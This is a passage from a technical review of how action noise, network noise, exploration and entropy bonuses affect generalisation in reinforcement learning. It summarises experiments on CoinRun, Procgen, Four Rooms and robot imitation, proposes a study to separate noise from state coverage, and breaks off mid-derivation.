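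A wrapper now imposes random actions with ε = 0.1. One of the four actions is fatal next to the pit, so each of the ten moves has a 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025 chance of ending in a fall. The chance of surviving all ten is 0.975¹⁰, or about 0.78, so the agent falls about 22% of the time. In the upper row, it takes at least two slips to fall, and the overall risk is below 1%. Ignoring the time lost to harmless slips, the expected returns are:

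| Route | Without noise | With ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, 11 moves | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Detour, 13 moves | 0.89 | 0.88 |

An agent that learns well under this noise takes the detour. Even with ε = 0.01, the 2.5% risk of falling outweighs the 2% reduction in return from discounting over the longer route. When the experimenter removes the wrapper, the two extra moves serve no purpose, but the agent keeps making them unless it trains further.

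The waste is small here because the detour is short. At ε = 0.1, a detour of 20 extra moves would still be better than the direct route, but following it without noise would reduce the return by about 18%. The harm therefore depends on how far the agent has to go to avoid dangers that only the noise creates.

Sutton and Barto give a similar example in which the noise comes from the agent's own exploration at ε = 0.1. Each step costs 1 point, and falling off the cliff costs 100 points and returns the agent to the start. They compare two algorithms:

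- **Sarsa** learns the value of the actions the agent really takes, including random ones. It learns the longer, safer path.
- **Q-learning**, the method behind DQN, ignores the random actions still to come. It learns the values of the shortest path, along the edge.

During training on the cliff-walking task, Q-learning earns less reward than Sarsa because its random actions sometimes send the agent over the cliff. But if exploration stopped, Q-learning would have the better policy. So whether an agent's own noise distorts what it learns depends on the algorithm.

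Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, give a three-state example in which exploration reverses the order of two actions. The actions are worth 75.8 and 74.9 without exploration, but 58.6 and 58.8 if the agent explores half the time. The reversal matters much less than the exploration, since choosing the wrong action without exploration loses only 0.9 points. Exploration lowers the value of the best choice by 17, though most of this loss disappears when the exploration stops. Singh and colleagues add that the difference can be greater in other environments.

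### Three ways that network noise damages training

Igl and colleagues studied randomness inside the network, such as dropout and batch normalisation. Their concern is that in reinforcement learning the network chooses the actions that produce its training data, so the noise affects the data too, whereas a noisy network in supervised learning still trains on the same examples. They don't object to randomness in general, and they note that robotics researchers often randomise simulators so that policies will work on real robots.

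Igl and colleagues worked with PPO, which trains a policy alongside a *critic*, an estimate V(s) of the value of each state. PPO collects experience with a *rollout policy* πᵣ and then uses this experience for several updates of the current policy π. Leaving out PPO's clipping, the update follows the gradient

G(πᵣ, π, V) = E[ Σₜ (π(aₜ|sₜ) / πᵣ(aₜ|sₜ)) × ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) × (rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)) ],

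where E is the average over runs collected with πᵣ. The last factor estimates how much better the action turned out than expected, and ∇log π is the change to the network that would make the action more likely. The ratio, or *importance weight*, corrects for the difference between the policy that collected the data and the one that is learning from it.

Noise in the network can enter this formula in three places. One is data collection, where it can make the agent take bad actions. If dropout turns off units that the agent needs to time a jump, it may hit an obstacle, and the episode ends before the agent observes any later rewards. The data then contain less information about the rest of the level.

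The importance weights also become noisier, because dropout turns off different units during collection and during the update. *Consistent Dropout for Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Hausknecht and Nolan Wagener, 2022) reports that in a small untrained network with four possible actions and 25% dropout, two passes over the same state produced different most likely actions 51% of the time.

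Finally, the noise makes the critic's estimates vary. Errors in these estimates affect both the policy update, which uses them to evaluate actions, and the critic's own update, which uses its estimate for the next state as part of the target.

### Selective Noise Injection

Selective Noise Injection (SNI), proposed by Igl and colleagues, uses the noise only where it regularises the policy and suspends it elsewhere. For batch normalisation, suspending the noise can mean using running averages instead of the current batch's statistics. For dropout, they found that keeping one random set of dropped units throughout data collection and the updates that follow worked better than switching dropout off. A policy with suspended noise still samples its actions.

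SNI replaces the usual gradient with a mixture:

G_SNI = λG(π̄ᵣ, π̄, V̄) + (1 − λ)G(π̄ᵣ, π, V̄).

Both terms use data collected without fresh noise and a critic without noise, which prevents needless bad actions and keeps the value estimates steady. The policy being updated has fresh noise only in the term weighted by 1 − λ, where the noise provides the regularisation. Its importance weights vary less in the term weighted by λ because that noise is absent. Igl and colleagues expected the λ term to matter most early in training, before the network has learned to compensate for the noise.

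They combined SNI with a regulariser of their own, the Information Bottleneck Actor Critic (IBAC). Its network converts each state into a random code z and chooses actions from that code. The training loss includes the penalty

β × KL(p(z|s) ‖ N(0, I)),

which measures how far the code's distribution departs from a standard normal distribution that is the same for every state. To keep the penalty low, the network has to discard details of the state that don't help it choose good actions. Igl and colleagues expected this to help early in training, when an agent has seen few different states and can easily learn accidental patterns.

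They first tested this idea on an artificial classification task, in which each example carried two patterns that revealed its class, but only one still worked on the test data. Models trained with the information bottleneck relied more on that pattern than models trained with the other regularisers, particularly when there were few examples.

### Results on Multiroom and CoinRun

In Multiroom, an agent must cross one, two or three rooms connected by doors to reach a goal. It can turn, move forward and open or close doors. Each episode has a new random layout, so the agent must learn skills that transfer between layouts to make any progress. Igl and colleagues trained each type of agent 30 times. IBAC with SNI solved 43% of the two-room layouts and 21% of the three-room layouts. They report that the other fully trained agents solved fewer than 3% of the two-room layouts and none with three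 rooms.

These figures reflect the information bottleneck as well as SNI, so they don't measure the harm from noise alone. Comparing IBAC with and without SNI is more informative. SNI improved performance in the larger layouts but slightly reduced it in the one-room layouts. Igl and colleagues attribute the reduction to the less random policy. So the same noise seems to have helped with an easy task and hurt with harder ones.

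On CoinRun, they trained agents on the same 500 levels as Cobbe and colleagues but tested them only on new levels of the highest difficulty. The baseline already used weight decay and data augmentation. Adding dropout or batch normalisation lowered the score on these new levels, and batch normalisation did worst. SNI reduced the damage from dropout but didn't eliminate it. IBAC with SNI clearly beat the baseline.

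The poor result for batch normalisation need not contradict Cobbe and colleagues' success in combining it with weight decay and augmentation. They didn't report results for weight decay and augmentation without batch normalisation, the combination that Igl and colleagues found worked better.

The dropout results only partly support the noisy-gradient explanation. Agents learned fastest with λ = 1, when no fresh noise entered the update, as the explanation predicts, but all versions of dropout ended at roughly the same score, well below the baseline. Igl and colleagues suggest that the benefit of adding dropout to weight decay and augmentation may be too small to make up for the instability it causes. The CoinRun results come from only three runs per method.

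IBAC with SNI later did much worse on a wider set of games. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) compared several algorithms trained on 200 levels of each of the 16 Procgen games. On a scale where ordinary PPO scores 100 on new levels, IBAC with SNI scored 102.9, with a standard deviation of 8.6 over ten runs. A method based on data augmentation scored 139.7, and the paper's own method, IDAAC, scored 163.7.

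Raileanu and Fergus also describe a problem with the critic that is unrelated to noise. In the Procgen game Ninja, two levels can begin with situations that call for the same action, but a PPO agent needs 24 steps to finish one and 50 to finish the other. The starting states have different values because the reward comes later in the longer level. To predict these values, the critic has to recognise the level, for instance by its background. Agents usually share one network between the critic and the policy, so the policy may come to depend on the same details. IDAAC avoids this by using separate networks and by discouraging the policy network from encoding how far along an episode is.

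When Raileanu and Fergus trained PPO agents on more levels, the critic's errors grew and the scores on new levels improved. This shows that a more accurate critic doesn't always come with better generalisation. It doesn't prove that an inaccurate critic helps, since the number of levels could have caused both changes. SNI steadies the critic and can make learning more efficient, but it doesn't stop a shared network from memorising levels.

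### Which problems also affect random and sticky actions

Most of Igl and colleagues' experiments test noise in the network, so their results don't carry over directly to random or sticky actions. Of the three problems, only the damage to the data clearly occurs with both kinds of noise. In CoinRun, either dropout or an action wrapper can cause a jump that kills the character. SNI can't fix this for a wrapper because the wrapper adds noise only while the agent collects data, so suspending the noise then would remove it altogether.

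Sticky actions shouldn't make the importance weights noisier if the agent records the actions it requested. Each weight is the ratio of a run's probability under the target policy to its probability under the behavior policy. Sutton and Barto show that the environment's transition probabilities cancel in this ratio because they are the same for both policies, and the noise from sticky actions is part of those transitions.

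Software can still get this wrong if it records the executed random action as though the policy had chosen it. Suppose the policy gives an action a probability of 0.001, and 10% of the time a wrapper replaces the policy's choice with a uniform draw from four actions. The action's true probability is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.0259, about 26 times the recorded value, so the update gives that action far too much weight. An entropy bonus doesn't cause this problem, because it makes the policy itself more random and the recorded probabilities are therefore correct.

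This view partly applies to the critic. Action noise makes the returns that the critic learns from more variable, although, unlike dropout, it doesn't change the critic's estimate for a given state. On the direct route past the pit, for example, an agent gets a return of about 0.9 or 0, depending on whether it slips, so the critic needs more episodes to estimate the average accurately.

Action noise should therefore do the most harm where a single wrong action can end an episode or force a long detour. CoinRun has many such dangers, but random actions improved scores on new CoinRun levels, although the agents needed longer training. In that experiment, the benefit for generalisation outweighed any damage the noise did to the data.

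### Reusing the same noise

Hausknecht and Wagener's remedy for dropout, *consistent dropout*, is simpler than SNI. It records which units were dropped at each step during collection and drops the same units when the network updates on that step. Any change in an action's probability then comes from learning, not from a new random draw.

Hausknecht and Wagener tested consistent dropout on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot. With 25% dropout, PPO reached 21% of its score without dropout when it drew new units to drop for each update, and 82% when it reused the stored ones. A2C failed completely with new draws but reached 72% with stored units. Results on Atari were mixed. On Breakout with 50% dropout, PPO did worse with stored units (28%) than with new draws (53%). Hausknecht and Wagener observed that policies trained with consistent dropout could become overconfident, and they suspected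 that small amounts of mismatched dropout sometimes help PPO by keeping the policy more random.

They also found that the CoinRun code already used a variant of consistent dropout, which Cobbe and colleagues hadn't mentioned. Changing dropout masks between collection and update therefore can't explain why dropout did worse than action noise on CoinRun. Batch normalisation may still have had its own mismatch.

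Agents with consistent dropout still did slightly worse on average in the robot tasks than agents without any dropout, as one might expect when training and testing take place in the same environment. Hausknecht and Wagener didn't test whether consistent dropout improves performance in new environments.

### Changing the amount of noise during training

*Annealing*, which means changing the strength of the noise gradually, can remove the wasted detour. In the cliff example, both Sarsa and Q-learning end up on the shortest path if ε slowly falls to zero. Singh and colleagues proved a general version of this result for Sarsa with two conditions on the exploration:

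- The agent keeps trying every action in every state that it continues to visit.
- In the limit, the agent always takes the action with the highest estimated value.

One suitable schedule is ε = c/n(s), where n(s) is the number of visits to state s and c is a constant between 0 and 1. With c = 0.5, the agent has a 5% chance of exploring on its tenth visit to a state and a 0.05% chance on its thousandth. The proof requires a table with a separate entry for every state and action, so it doesn't guarantee the same result for neural networks. Singh and colleagues also note that an agent adapts more slowly to changes as its exploration declines.

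Atari agents already reduce some of the randomness during training. Dopamine's default settings lower DQN's rate of random actions over the first million frames, then hold it at 1% for the rest of training. The sticky-action probability, however, normally stays at 0.25. Lowering it to zero would let the agent adjust to the original game, but would also give it another chance to exploit the game's determinism.

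Lu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics Generalization via Information Bottleneck in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, anneal in the opposite direction. They start with a noise-free network and gradually add noise by raising β, the weight of an information bottleneck similar to the one in IBAC. A large penalty at the start can prevent the agent from learning a good policy. Once the agent has learned which information is useful, it only has to discard the rest.

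They tested this on CartPole, in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole. The agent trained with a narrow range of pole lengths and pushing forces and then faced 20 unseen combinations. As β rose from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵, the agent succeeded on more of them, but above 10⁻⁵ its performance dropped sharply.

The two schedules suit different kinds of noise. Exploration helps most early in training, when the agent doesn't yet know which actions are good, and becomes harmful once it does. Noise inside the network disrupts learning most at that early stage, because it can keep the agent from finding a workable policy, but it may be more useful later as a regulariser. An experimenter who reduces both kinds of noise at the same time could therefore remove the network noise just as it begins to help.

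## Whether the gain comes from noise or from visiting more states

Random actions helped agents on new CoinRun levels, and there are two possible explanations. The noise itself may stop the network from fitting accidental details of the training levels, as dropout is meant to do. Or the noise may only take the agent to states it would otherwise miss, in which case other ways of reaching those states should work as well, and some may work better.

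Noise and wider state coverage are hard to separate, because almost any noise in the actions or starting states also makes the agent visit more states. But several experiments change one much more than the other, and most of them suggest that the gain comes from coverage.

### Tests in states the agent could have visited

Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024), in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, call a state *reachable* if some policy could encounter it in the training levels. A new starting cell in a training maze is reachable, but a maze with different walls is not, because no action moves the walls. An agent that knows the best action in every reachable state will do perfectly from any reachable start, even if it has stored those actions in a lookup table. Visiting more states during training therefore helps in tests that begin from reachable states, but a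 good score on them is no evidence that the agent hasn't memorised the levels.

An experiment of this kind comes from Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. In an empty five-by-five grid, the agent always trains from one corner and has to reach the next corner along the same side. In the test, it starts from the corner diagonally opposite the goal. The agents kept their Q-values in a table, so no neural network could help or hurt. One group explored with epsilon-greedy. The other used an upper confidence bound (UCB), which means choosing the action with the highest value of

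Q(s, a) + c√(log t / N(s, a)),

where t is the number of steps so far, N(s, a) is how often the agent has tried the action in that state, and c sets the strength of the bonus. With c = 1, after 1,000 steps, an action tried once gets a bonus of 2.63 and an action tried 100 times gets 0.26.

Both groups learned the best route in training. From the new corner, the UCB agents still almost always took the best route, while the epsilon-greedy agents did worse and varied widely over 100 runs. Jiang and colleagues tried ten settings of each method and reported the one with the best test score, so poor tuning can't explain the difference. UCB makes no random choices except to break ties, so here the less random method generalised better.

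Epsilon-greedy does badly because its random steps rarely take the agent far. At ε = 0.1, once the agent prefers to move straight along the side, the chance of four random steps in a row away from it is 0.025⁴, or about one in 2.6 million. The agent could also drift across more slowly, but its preferred moves keep taking it back towards the goal. Korkmaz cites a proof that epsilon-greedy may take exponentially long to explore an environment. For example, in a corridor where one of two actions leads forward and the other leads back to the start, an agent choosing at random gets through 20 cells about once in a million attempts.

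Random starts avoid this problem, because the experimenter can put the agent in places it wouldn't reach alone. Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, tested them on simulated robots. In the standard version of the walking task, the robot starts upright and close to its normal gait, and the episode ends if it falls. Agents trained this way walked well, but a small push made them fall over, and they couldn't get up. They had experienced plenty of action noise, since they sampled their actions from a Gaussian distribution throughout training. An oversized network wasn't the cause either, because some of these policies were linear functions of the robot's sensor readings.

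Rajeswaran and colleagues then designed versions of the tasks with more varied starts. The walker began some episodes lying on the ground, and a swimming robot began facing in random directions. The researchers tested the agents by pushing the walker and a one-legged hopper for half a second, turning the swimmer off course, and measuring how far each robot travelled. Agents trained with varied starts did best. These agents had never been pushed in training, so Rajeswaran and colleagues attribute their robustness entirely to the states they had visited.

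The new versions also had different rewards and physical parameters, such as mass and joint strength, and no longer ended early. The most informative comparison is therefore with agents trained without early endings but from a narrow range of starts. These agents could have practised getting up after a fall, yet they coped less well with the disturbances. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports a similar result for two other simulated robots, and that a broader range of starts slowed learning.

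### How familiar levels can help with unfamiliar ones

It is less obvious why visiting more states should help in a level that the agent could never have entered during training. Weltevrede and colleagues explain it with an example in which the levels are crosses in a five-by-five grid. The agent starts at the end of an arm and has to reach the centre. Each of the four training levels has a different starting arm and background colour. The ends of neighbouring arms are connected, so an agent that doesn't head straight for the centre can visit all four arms. The test levels have a white background, and the agent can't reach them from the training levels because it can't change the colour.

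If the agent takes only the direct paths, the colour alone determines the correct action. On the blue level, for example, the correct action is always "down". The agent can get a perfect score by learning one action per colour, but that policy is useless on a white background. The direct paths contain only 8 of the 32 reachable combinations of position and colour. Across all 32, each colour occurs equally often with each of the four correct actions, so colour no longer predicts the correct action and the network has to use the position instead.

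Weltevrede and colleagues trained 100 PPO agents on the four levels. The agents solved these training levels almost perfectly but often failed on white levels. Another 100 agents began each episode with up to eight random moves before PPO took over, and they did much better on the white levels. Both groups had the same entropy bonus, with a coefficient of 0.01, so some randomness in the policy was not enough to produce this improvement. As an ordinary PPO agent settles on a route, it trains almost entirely on the direct paths.

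The extra states work like data augmentation. A position on the blue level and the same position on the red level are the same image in different colours, and the correct action is the same in both. Exploration provides these copies without anyone having to know beforehand that colour is irrelevant, as researchers must when they recolour images themselves.

Exploration can break a correlation only if the agent can reach states where the correlation fails. In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball wherever the agent goes, so visiting more states would not stop the agent from relying on the paddle's position instead of the ball's. Exploration also adds little when the agent already visits most states, which may be why random starts brought only small gains in the 2018 maze experiments.

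### Why wrong targets undo part of the gain

Weltevrede and colleagues tested the idea on a larger scale in Four Rooms, a grid of four rooms connected by narrow doorways. The agent can turn left, turn right or move forward, and earns 1 point for reaching the goal. Levels differ in the agent's start, the goal and the positions of the doorways. DQN agents trained on 200 levels and were then tested on 200 others with new doorway positions, which made those levels unreachable from the training levels.

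In one version, the researchers added a small proportion of random transitions to DQN's memory, each a single recorded step from some state in a training level. The training score hardly changed, and the score on new levels rose slightly. This is good evidence that the gain comes from covering more states, because the agent learned about more states without acting more randomly. But the average error of its Q-values across all states in the training levels also increased.

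This happened because DQN's targets rely on its own estimate for the next state, which may be wrong. Suppose the agent is ten moves from the goal and γ is 0.99. The right action is to move forward, which is worth 0.99⁹, or 0.914. In a random transition, the agent turns left instead and is then 11 moves from the goal, so the turn is worth 0.99¹¹, or 0.895. If the agent has never continued from that position, its estimate there is a guess. A guess of 0.95 gives the turn a target of 0.99 × 0.95, or 0.941, and the agent learns to prefer the wrong action. The error then spreads to other states whose targets depend on this one.

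Even a wrong target can help a little, since on the crosses it would still weaken the link between colour and action. But no general rule predicts wrong targets, so the network can fit them only by using accidental details, such as a particular combination of colour and position. The extra states thus remove some false correlations and introduce others. In Four Rooms the net effect was a small gain, and Weltevrede and colleagues expected a larger one if the targets were accurate.

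### Explore-Go

Their method, Explore-Go, changes how each training episode begins:

1. Draw a number k at random between 0 and a maximum K.
2. Explore for k steps with a policy that ignores the reward.
3. Treat the state reached as the start of the episode, and clear any memory of the steps so far.
4. Let the usual algorithm play from there, and train it only on this second part.

Explore-Go is therefore a form of random starts that doesn't require the experimenter to know which states are possible. It resembles the no-op starts used on Atari, except that the agent moves around instead of waiting. The targets become more accurate because the agent then pursues the goal from the new state and sees the results of its own choices. The method also suits PPO, which needs data from its current policy, because all the data collected after the exploration come from that policy. Only the distribution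 of starting states changes. The agent skips the exploration during tests.

The table summarises the results on new levels. The Procgen results come from *Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the method.

| Environment | Algorithm | Effect of Explore-Go on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured crosses | PPO | Clear gain, slower learning |
| Four Rooms | DQN | Clear gain |
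| Four Rooms | PPO | Clear gain, lower training score |
| My Way Home, a first-person 3D maze | APPO, a parallel PPO | Clear gain, similar training score |
| Two robot tasks, numerical input | SAC | Slight gain, possibly chance |
| Two robot tasks, image input | RAD (SAC with random image cropping) | Clear gain on one task |
| 16 Procgen games | PPO | No significant difference in 11, perhaps better in 3, perhaps worse in 2 |

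In Four Rooms, the researchers could list every reachable state and calculate its true value, so they could check whether more exploration would have been enough. They compared Explore-Go with two DQN agents that explored more throughout training. One had a much larger exploration bonus. The other used temporally equalised exploration (TEE), a technique from Jiang and colleagues in which parallel copies of the agent explore to different degrees. TEE tried a larger share of the possible states and actions than Explore-Go, but its value estimates were less accurate and it scored lower on new levels. The agent with the larger bonus had more varied data than the baseline, but its value estimates were no more accurate, and it also generalised worse than Explore-Go.

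In another test, Weltevrede and colleagues put Explore-Go's exploratory steps back into DQN's replay buffer. The value error rose and the score on new levels fell, even though the agent trained on more data. They say these results don't fully isolate the trade-off between coverage and accuracy, but the results still count against the idea that more variety is always better.

The main drawback is wasted steps. In Four Rooms, K was 50, so the main agent never trained on the first 25 steps of an episode, on average. The comparisons count these steps, so Explore-Go did better in Four Rooms with less training data. The exact value of K mattered little, but a very small K hardly adds variety to the starting states, and a very large K leaves too little of each episode for learning.

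On Procgen, this drawback often came with no benefit. Random moves were unlikely to lead anywhere new in these games, so the researchers trained a second agent to seek out unfamiliar screens for up to 200 steps. They suspect that this agent didn't explore well. The three games with possible gains (Bigfish, Plunder and Starpilot) all contain objects that move on their own, so the situation changes even if the player hardly moves. The Procgen results therefore show more about how hard it is to increase coverage than about how much coverage helps. By contrast, most of the successes come from tasks in which the agent has to reach a particular place or position.

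### Directed exploration on Procgen

Jiang and colleagues had more success on Procgen with agents that explore states they have too little experience of. These states are hard to identify because an agent's value estimate can be uncertain for two reasons. The agent may have visited the state too few times, which more visits can correct. Or the outcome may depend on something the agent can't observe, such as the length of a Ninja level, and then no number of visits will make the value certain.

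Their method, Exploration via Distributional Ensemble (EDE), separates the two. It is based on QR-DQN, which, like C51 and IQN, predicts the distribution of returns. EDE has several output layers that each make this prediction. Disagreement between them indicates a lack of experience, while a wide distribution on which they all agree indicates an outcome the agent can't predict. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of

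Q(s, a) + φσ(s, a),

where σ measures the disagreement and φ sets how strongly the agent explores. EDE adds TEE, so that each parallel copy of the agent has its own φ.

Over all 16 games, EDE's median test score was almost three times QR-DQN's, and its interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the scores, was more than twice as high. Its mean score was about the same as that of IDAAC, the strongest PPO-based method in the comparison.

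Less selective ways of exploring helped much less. A variant of epsilon-greedy that repeats each random action for several steps, to take the agent further away, improved QR-DQN only marginally. Noisy networks were the best of the alternatives but did worse than EDE. Two methods that seek out both kinds of uncertainty did worse than plain DQN. TEE alone scored lower than QR-DQN with the disagreement bonus alone, and EDE, which combines the two, beat both. Where the agent explores therefore seems to matter more than how randomly it acts.

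These are test scores, not generalisation gaps, so part of the gain may come from learning the training levels better. Jiang and colleagues count this as a benefit of exploration too. In Crafter, a survival game that generates a new world for every episode, replacing Rainbow's exploration method with EDE raised the score from 4.3% to 11.7%. The agent doesn't train on a small, fixed set of levels there, so the gain can't come from memorising them less.

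### Exploring during the test

Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023), in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, use exploration in a different way. They start from the observation that an agent trained only to explore transfers well to new levels. Its goal is to maximise the entropy of the states it visits,

H(d) = −Σₛ d(s) log d(s),

where d(s) is the share of the episode spent in state s. An entropy bonus, by contrast, rewards randomness in the actions. The two can come apart completely, since an agent that follows the left-hand wall of a maze may visit every corridor without making a single random choice. Zisselman and colleagues gave their exploring agent a memory so that it could learn such non-random strategies.

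In practice, the agent gets a reward at each step for reaching a screen that differs from the earlier screens of the episode. In Maze, it learned to visit every corridor and avoid the goal, because reaching it would end the episode. The table compares its generalisation gap with that of an agent trained on the game's own reward, after training on 200 levels.

| Game | Gap when exploring | Gap when seeking reward |
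|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1.7% | 38.8% |
| Jumper | 8.5% | 27.5% |
| Miner | 4.3% | 13.1% |

The two columns measure success at different tasks, so they don't show that exploring makes an agent better at finding the goal. Zisselman and colleagues suggest that exploration is harder to memorise because the right behaviour doesn't depend on where the reward is. But an agent can also explore to work out which memorised solution to use. In a separate experiment, they hid the walls and the goal from an agent with a memory. The agent could identify a training maze by bumping into its walls, and it solved 85% of the 128 it trained on, but in new mazes it did about as well as random play.

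Their algorithm, ExpGen, combines the exploring agent with ten networks trained on the game's reward. In a new level, if enough of the ten choose the same action, the agent takes it. Otherwise, the exploring agent takes over for a random number of steps to try to reach a state where they agree again. The table gives average scores on new levels for five of the 16 games. LEEP, an earlier method, also trains several networks but acts more or less at random when they disagree.

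| Game | PPO | LEEP | IDAAC | ExpGen with PPO | ExpGen with IDAAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5.6 | 6.6 | 5.6 | 8.3 | 7.8 |
| Heist | 2.4 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 |
| Jumper | 5.8 | 5.4 | 6.3 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Plunder | 7.8 | 4.4 | 23.3 | 5.5 | 23.6 |
| Leaper | 4.9 | 4.4 | 7.7 | 4.0 | 7.6 |

A score of 8.3 in Maze means the agent solved 83% of new levels. ExpGen helps most in games where the agent has to search for something. It doesn't help PPO in Plunder or Leaper, and all the methods do badly in Dodgeball.

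In Zisselman and colleagues' results, the PPO version of ExpGen outperforms LEEP on 15 of 16 games, all except Leaper, although they write that ExpGen does so on all games. They credit the advantage to trained exploration, which gets further than random actions. That is plausible, especially in Maze, but LEEP also trains its networks differently, giving each a separate part of the training levels and penalising disagreement between them.

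ExpGen doesn't show that visiting more states during training makes a policy generalise, because its ten reward-seeking networks train in the ordinary way. In a smaller but more relevant experiment, Zisselman and colleagues trained a single PPO agent in Maze on a mixture of the task and exploration rewards, with 10% of the weight on exploration. With the best discount factor, this agent did better on new mazes than PPO without the exploration reward, but not as well as ExpGen. Most of ExpGen's gain in Maze therefore seems to come from exploring during the test. The researchers warn that such exploration could be dangerous wherever one wrong action can cause a disaster.

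### Action noise in robot demonstrations

Robots often learn by imitating an expert instead of by trial and error. In this setting, there is a good theoretical argument that action noise helps by adding more states to the training data. A robot trained only on perfect demonstrations doesn't learn how to recover from its own small mistakes. Each mistake takes it further from the states in the data, which leads to larger mistakes. In the worst case, the error over T steps grows in proportion to Cᵀ for some C above 1. With C = 1.1 and 100 steps, the factor is almost 14,000.

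Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, study adding noise to the expert's actions in some of the demonstrations. The noise pushes the robot slightly off course, and the expert's next actions show how to get back. They prove that this can prevent the exponential growth if the expert recovers from small disturbances. In some unstable systems, no learning algorithm can prevent this growth using ordinary demonstrations alone.

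The noise needs to cover the directions in which mistakes would grow, not spread the robot evenly over all possible states, and the proof shows that plain noise of a fixed size does this. DAgger, the standard alternative, provides coverage without relying on added noise by letting the learner act and then asking the expert what it would have done in the states the learner reached. On the running robot HalfCheetah, sufficiently strong noise worked about as well as methods like DAgger. If noise had a benefit beyond coverage, one might have expected it to do better, although a tie in one task is weak evidence. On a humanoid robot, noise was more reliable, which Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues attribute to bad runs by the learner in DAgger and to overly aggressive shaping of the noise in DART, a related method.

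Noise in the recorded actions works differently from noise in the robot's movement. Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026), in *Beyond Validation Loss*, tested PostBC, a method that changes the actions a robot should imitate but leaves its observations unchanged. They use "coverage" in another sense, to mean the share of starting conditions from which a policy succeeds at least once in several attempts. Suppose one policy succeeds half the time from every start, and another always succeeds from half of the starts and never from the rest. Both have an average success rate of 50%, but with ten attempts from each start, the first succeeds at least once from 99.9% of starts and the second from 50%.

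PostBC increased the share of starts from which the robot succeeded within ten attempts, but on some tasks it lowered the average success rate. Sun and colleagues suggest that this happened because the changed actions no longer fitted the observations. When they instead generated new observations and actions together, coverage improved further and the success rate stayed the same or rose. Similarly, in Four Rooms, more variety helped less when the targets were inaccurate. But in a larger experiment, Sun and colleagues matched the size of the action noise to the natural variation in the robot's own actions, and the noise preserved coverage without lowering the average success rate.

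### An experiment to separate noise from coverage

None of these studies changes the noise and the coverage independently while keeping everything else the same. Four Rooms would be a good place to do so, because an experimenter can place the agent in any state and calculate every true value. The experiment would need four groups of PPO agents, all with the same 200 training levels, entropy bonus and number of training steps:

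- **Neither:** the agent trains normally from each level's usual start.
- **Both:** a wrapper replaces 10% of the agent's actions with random ones.
- **Coverage only:** there is no wrapper, but episodes start from states that the agents in the "both" group visited.
- **Noise only:** the wrapper is active, but the updates skip any state that the agents in the "neither" group never visited.

Every agent would then play levels with new doorway positions and no added noise. If coverage explains the gain, the coverage-only agents should do about as well as those with both, and the noise-only agents should do no better than those with neither. If the noise itself acts as a regulariser, the noise-only agents should improve. The share of the gain due to coverage would be roughly

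(coverage only − neither) / (both − neither).

For example, if agents with neither noise nor wider state coverage solved 60% of new levels, those with only wider coverage solved 68%, and those with both solved 70%, coverage would account for about 80% of the gain.

Two details could spoil the comparison. Agents that start in varied places still head for the goal, so they would spend more time near it than the noisy agents. The experimenter would have to adjust the starting states until both groups visited the same states about equally often. Skipping states in the noise-only group would leave the values of those states untrained, which could produce wrong targets. PPO can avoid this if it learns from each episode's complete return instead of from estimates for the next state, but the experimenter should still report the value error for every group.

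The same design could answer this question for CoinRun, where random actions helped most clearly. It would need a version of the game that can save and restore its exact state, so that the coverage-only agents could start from any state the noisy agents had visited.

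## Whether a higher-entropy policy is a more robust one

A larger entropy bonus raised scores on new CoinRun levels about as much as random actions did, and visiting a wider range of states may explain both gains. Some researchers argue that entropy may also make training easier, prepare the policy for changes in the environment, or stop it from repeating the same mistake in an unfamiliar level. Each argument has some support, but "robust" means something different in each, and few of the experiments tested agents on new levels.

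### What policy entropy measures

Experimenters usually report a policy's entropy as an average over the states the agent visits. The exponential of this average is the number of equally likely actions that would have the same entropy. With Procgen's 15 actions, the maximum entropy is log 15, or 2.71.

A policy's entropy can overstate how varied its behaviour is, because different actions may do the same thing. Keshari found that Procgen games have only 4 to 11 distinct actions, and that 32% to 66% of the measured entropy came from actions with identical effects. In Miner, for example, three actions move the character left. A policy that chooses evenly among them has an entropy of 1.10 but always moves left.

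Action entropy is also different from the entropy of visited states, which Zisselman and colleagues trained their exploring agents to maximise. In every Procgen game except Ninja, those agents had a smaller generalisation gap in exploration than PPO had in reward.

### Two kinds of entropy bonus

PPO's bonus acts on the policy separately at each visited state. It makes the agent more random there but gives it no credit for reaching states where it can act randomly later. *Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning*, by contrast, counts entropy as part of the reward and maximises

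J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ (rₜ + αH(π(·|sₜ))) ],

where α sets the price of entropy. The value of a state then includes all the entropy the agent expects to collect from there on. SAC works this way. According to *Policy Optimization Reinforcement Learning with Entropy Regularization* (2019), the two methods share a loss function and differ only in whether entropy enters the value estimates.

The difference can change where an agent goes. Suppose α is 0.1 and an agent can either collect a reward of 1 or spend ten steps in an empty room where all four moves are harmless. Without discounting, moving at random for those ten steps earns an entropy bonus of 10 × 0.1 × log 4, or about 1.39, so a maximum-entropy agent prefers the room. PPO's bonus would encourage an agent already in the room to move at random, but it wouldn't give the agent a reason to enter.

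Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, call the first kind of bonus "naive" and the second "proper". Their algorithms that counted future entropy scored as well as the standard versions or slightly better when tested on the same Atari games they had trained on.

### The policy that maximises reward plus entropy

A short derivation shows why the Boltzmann rule, with α as its temperature, gives the best trade-off between value and entropy in a single state. Let

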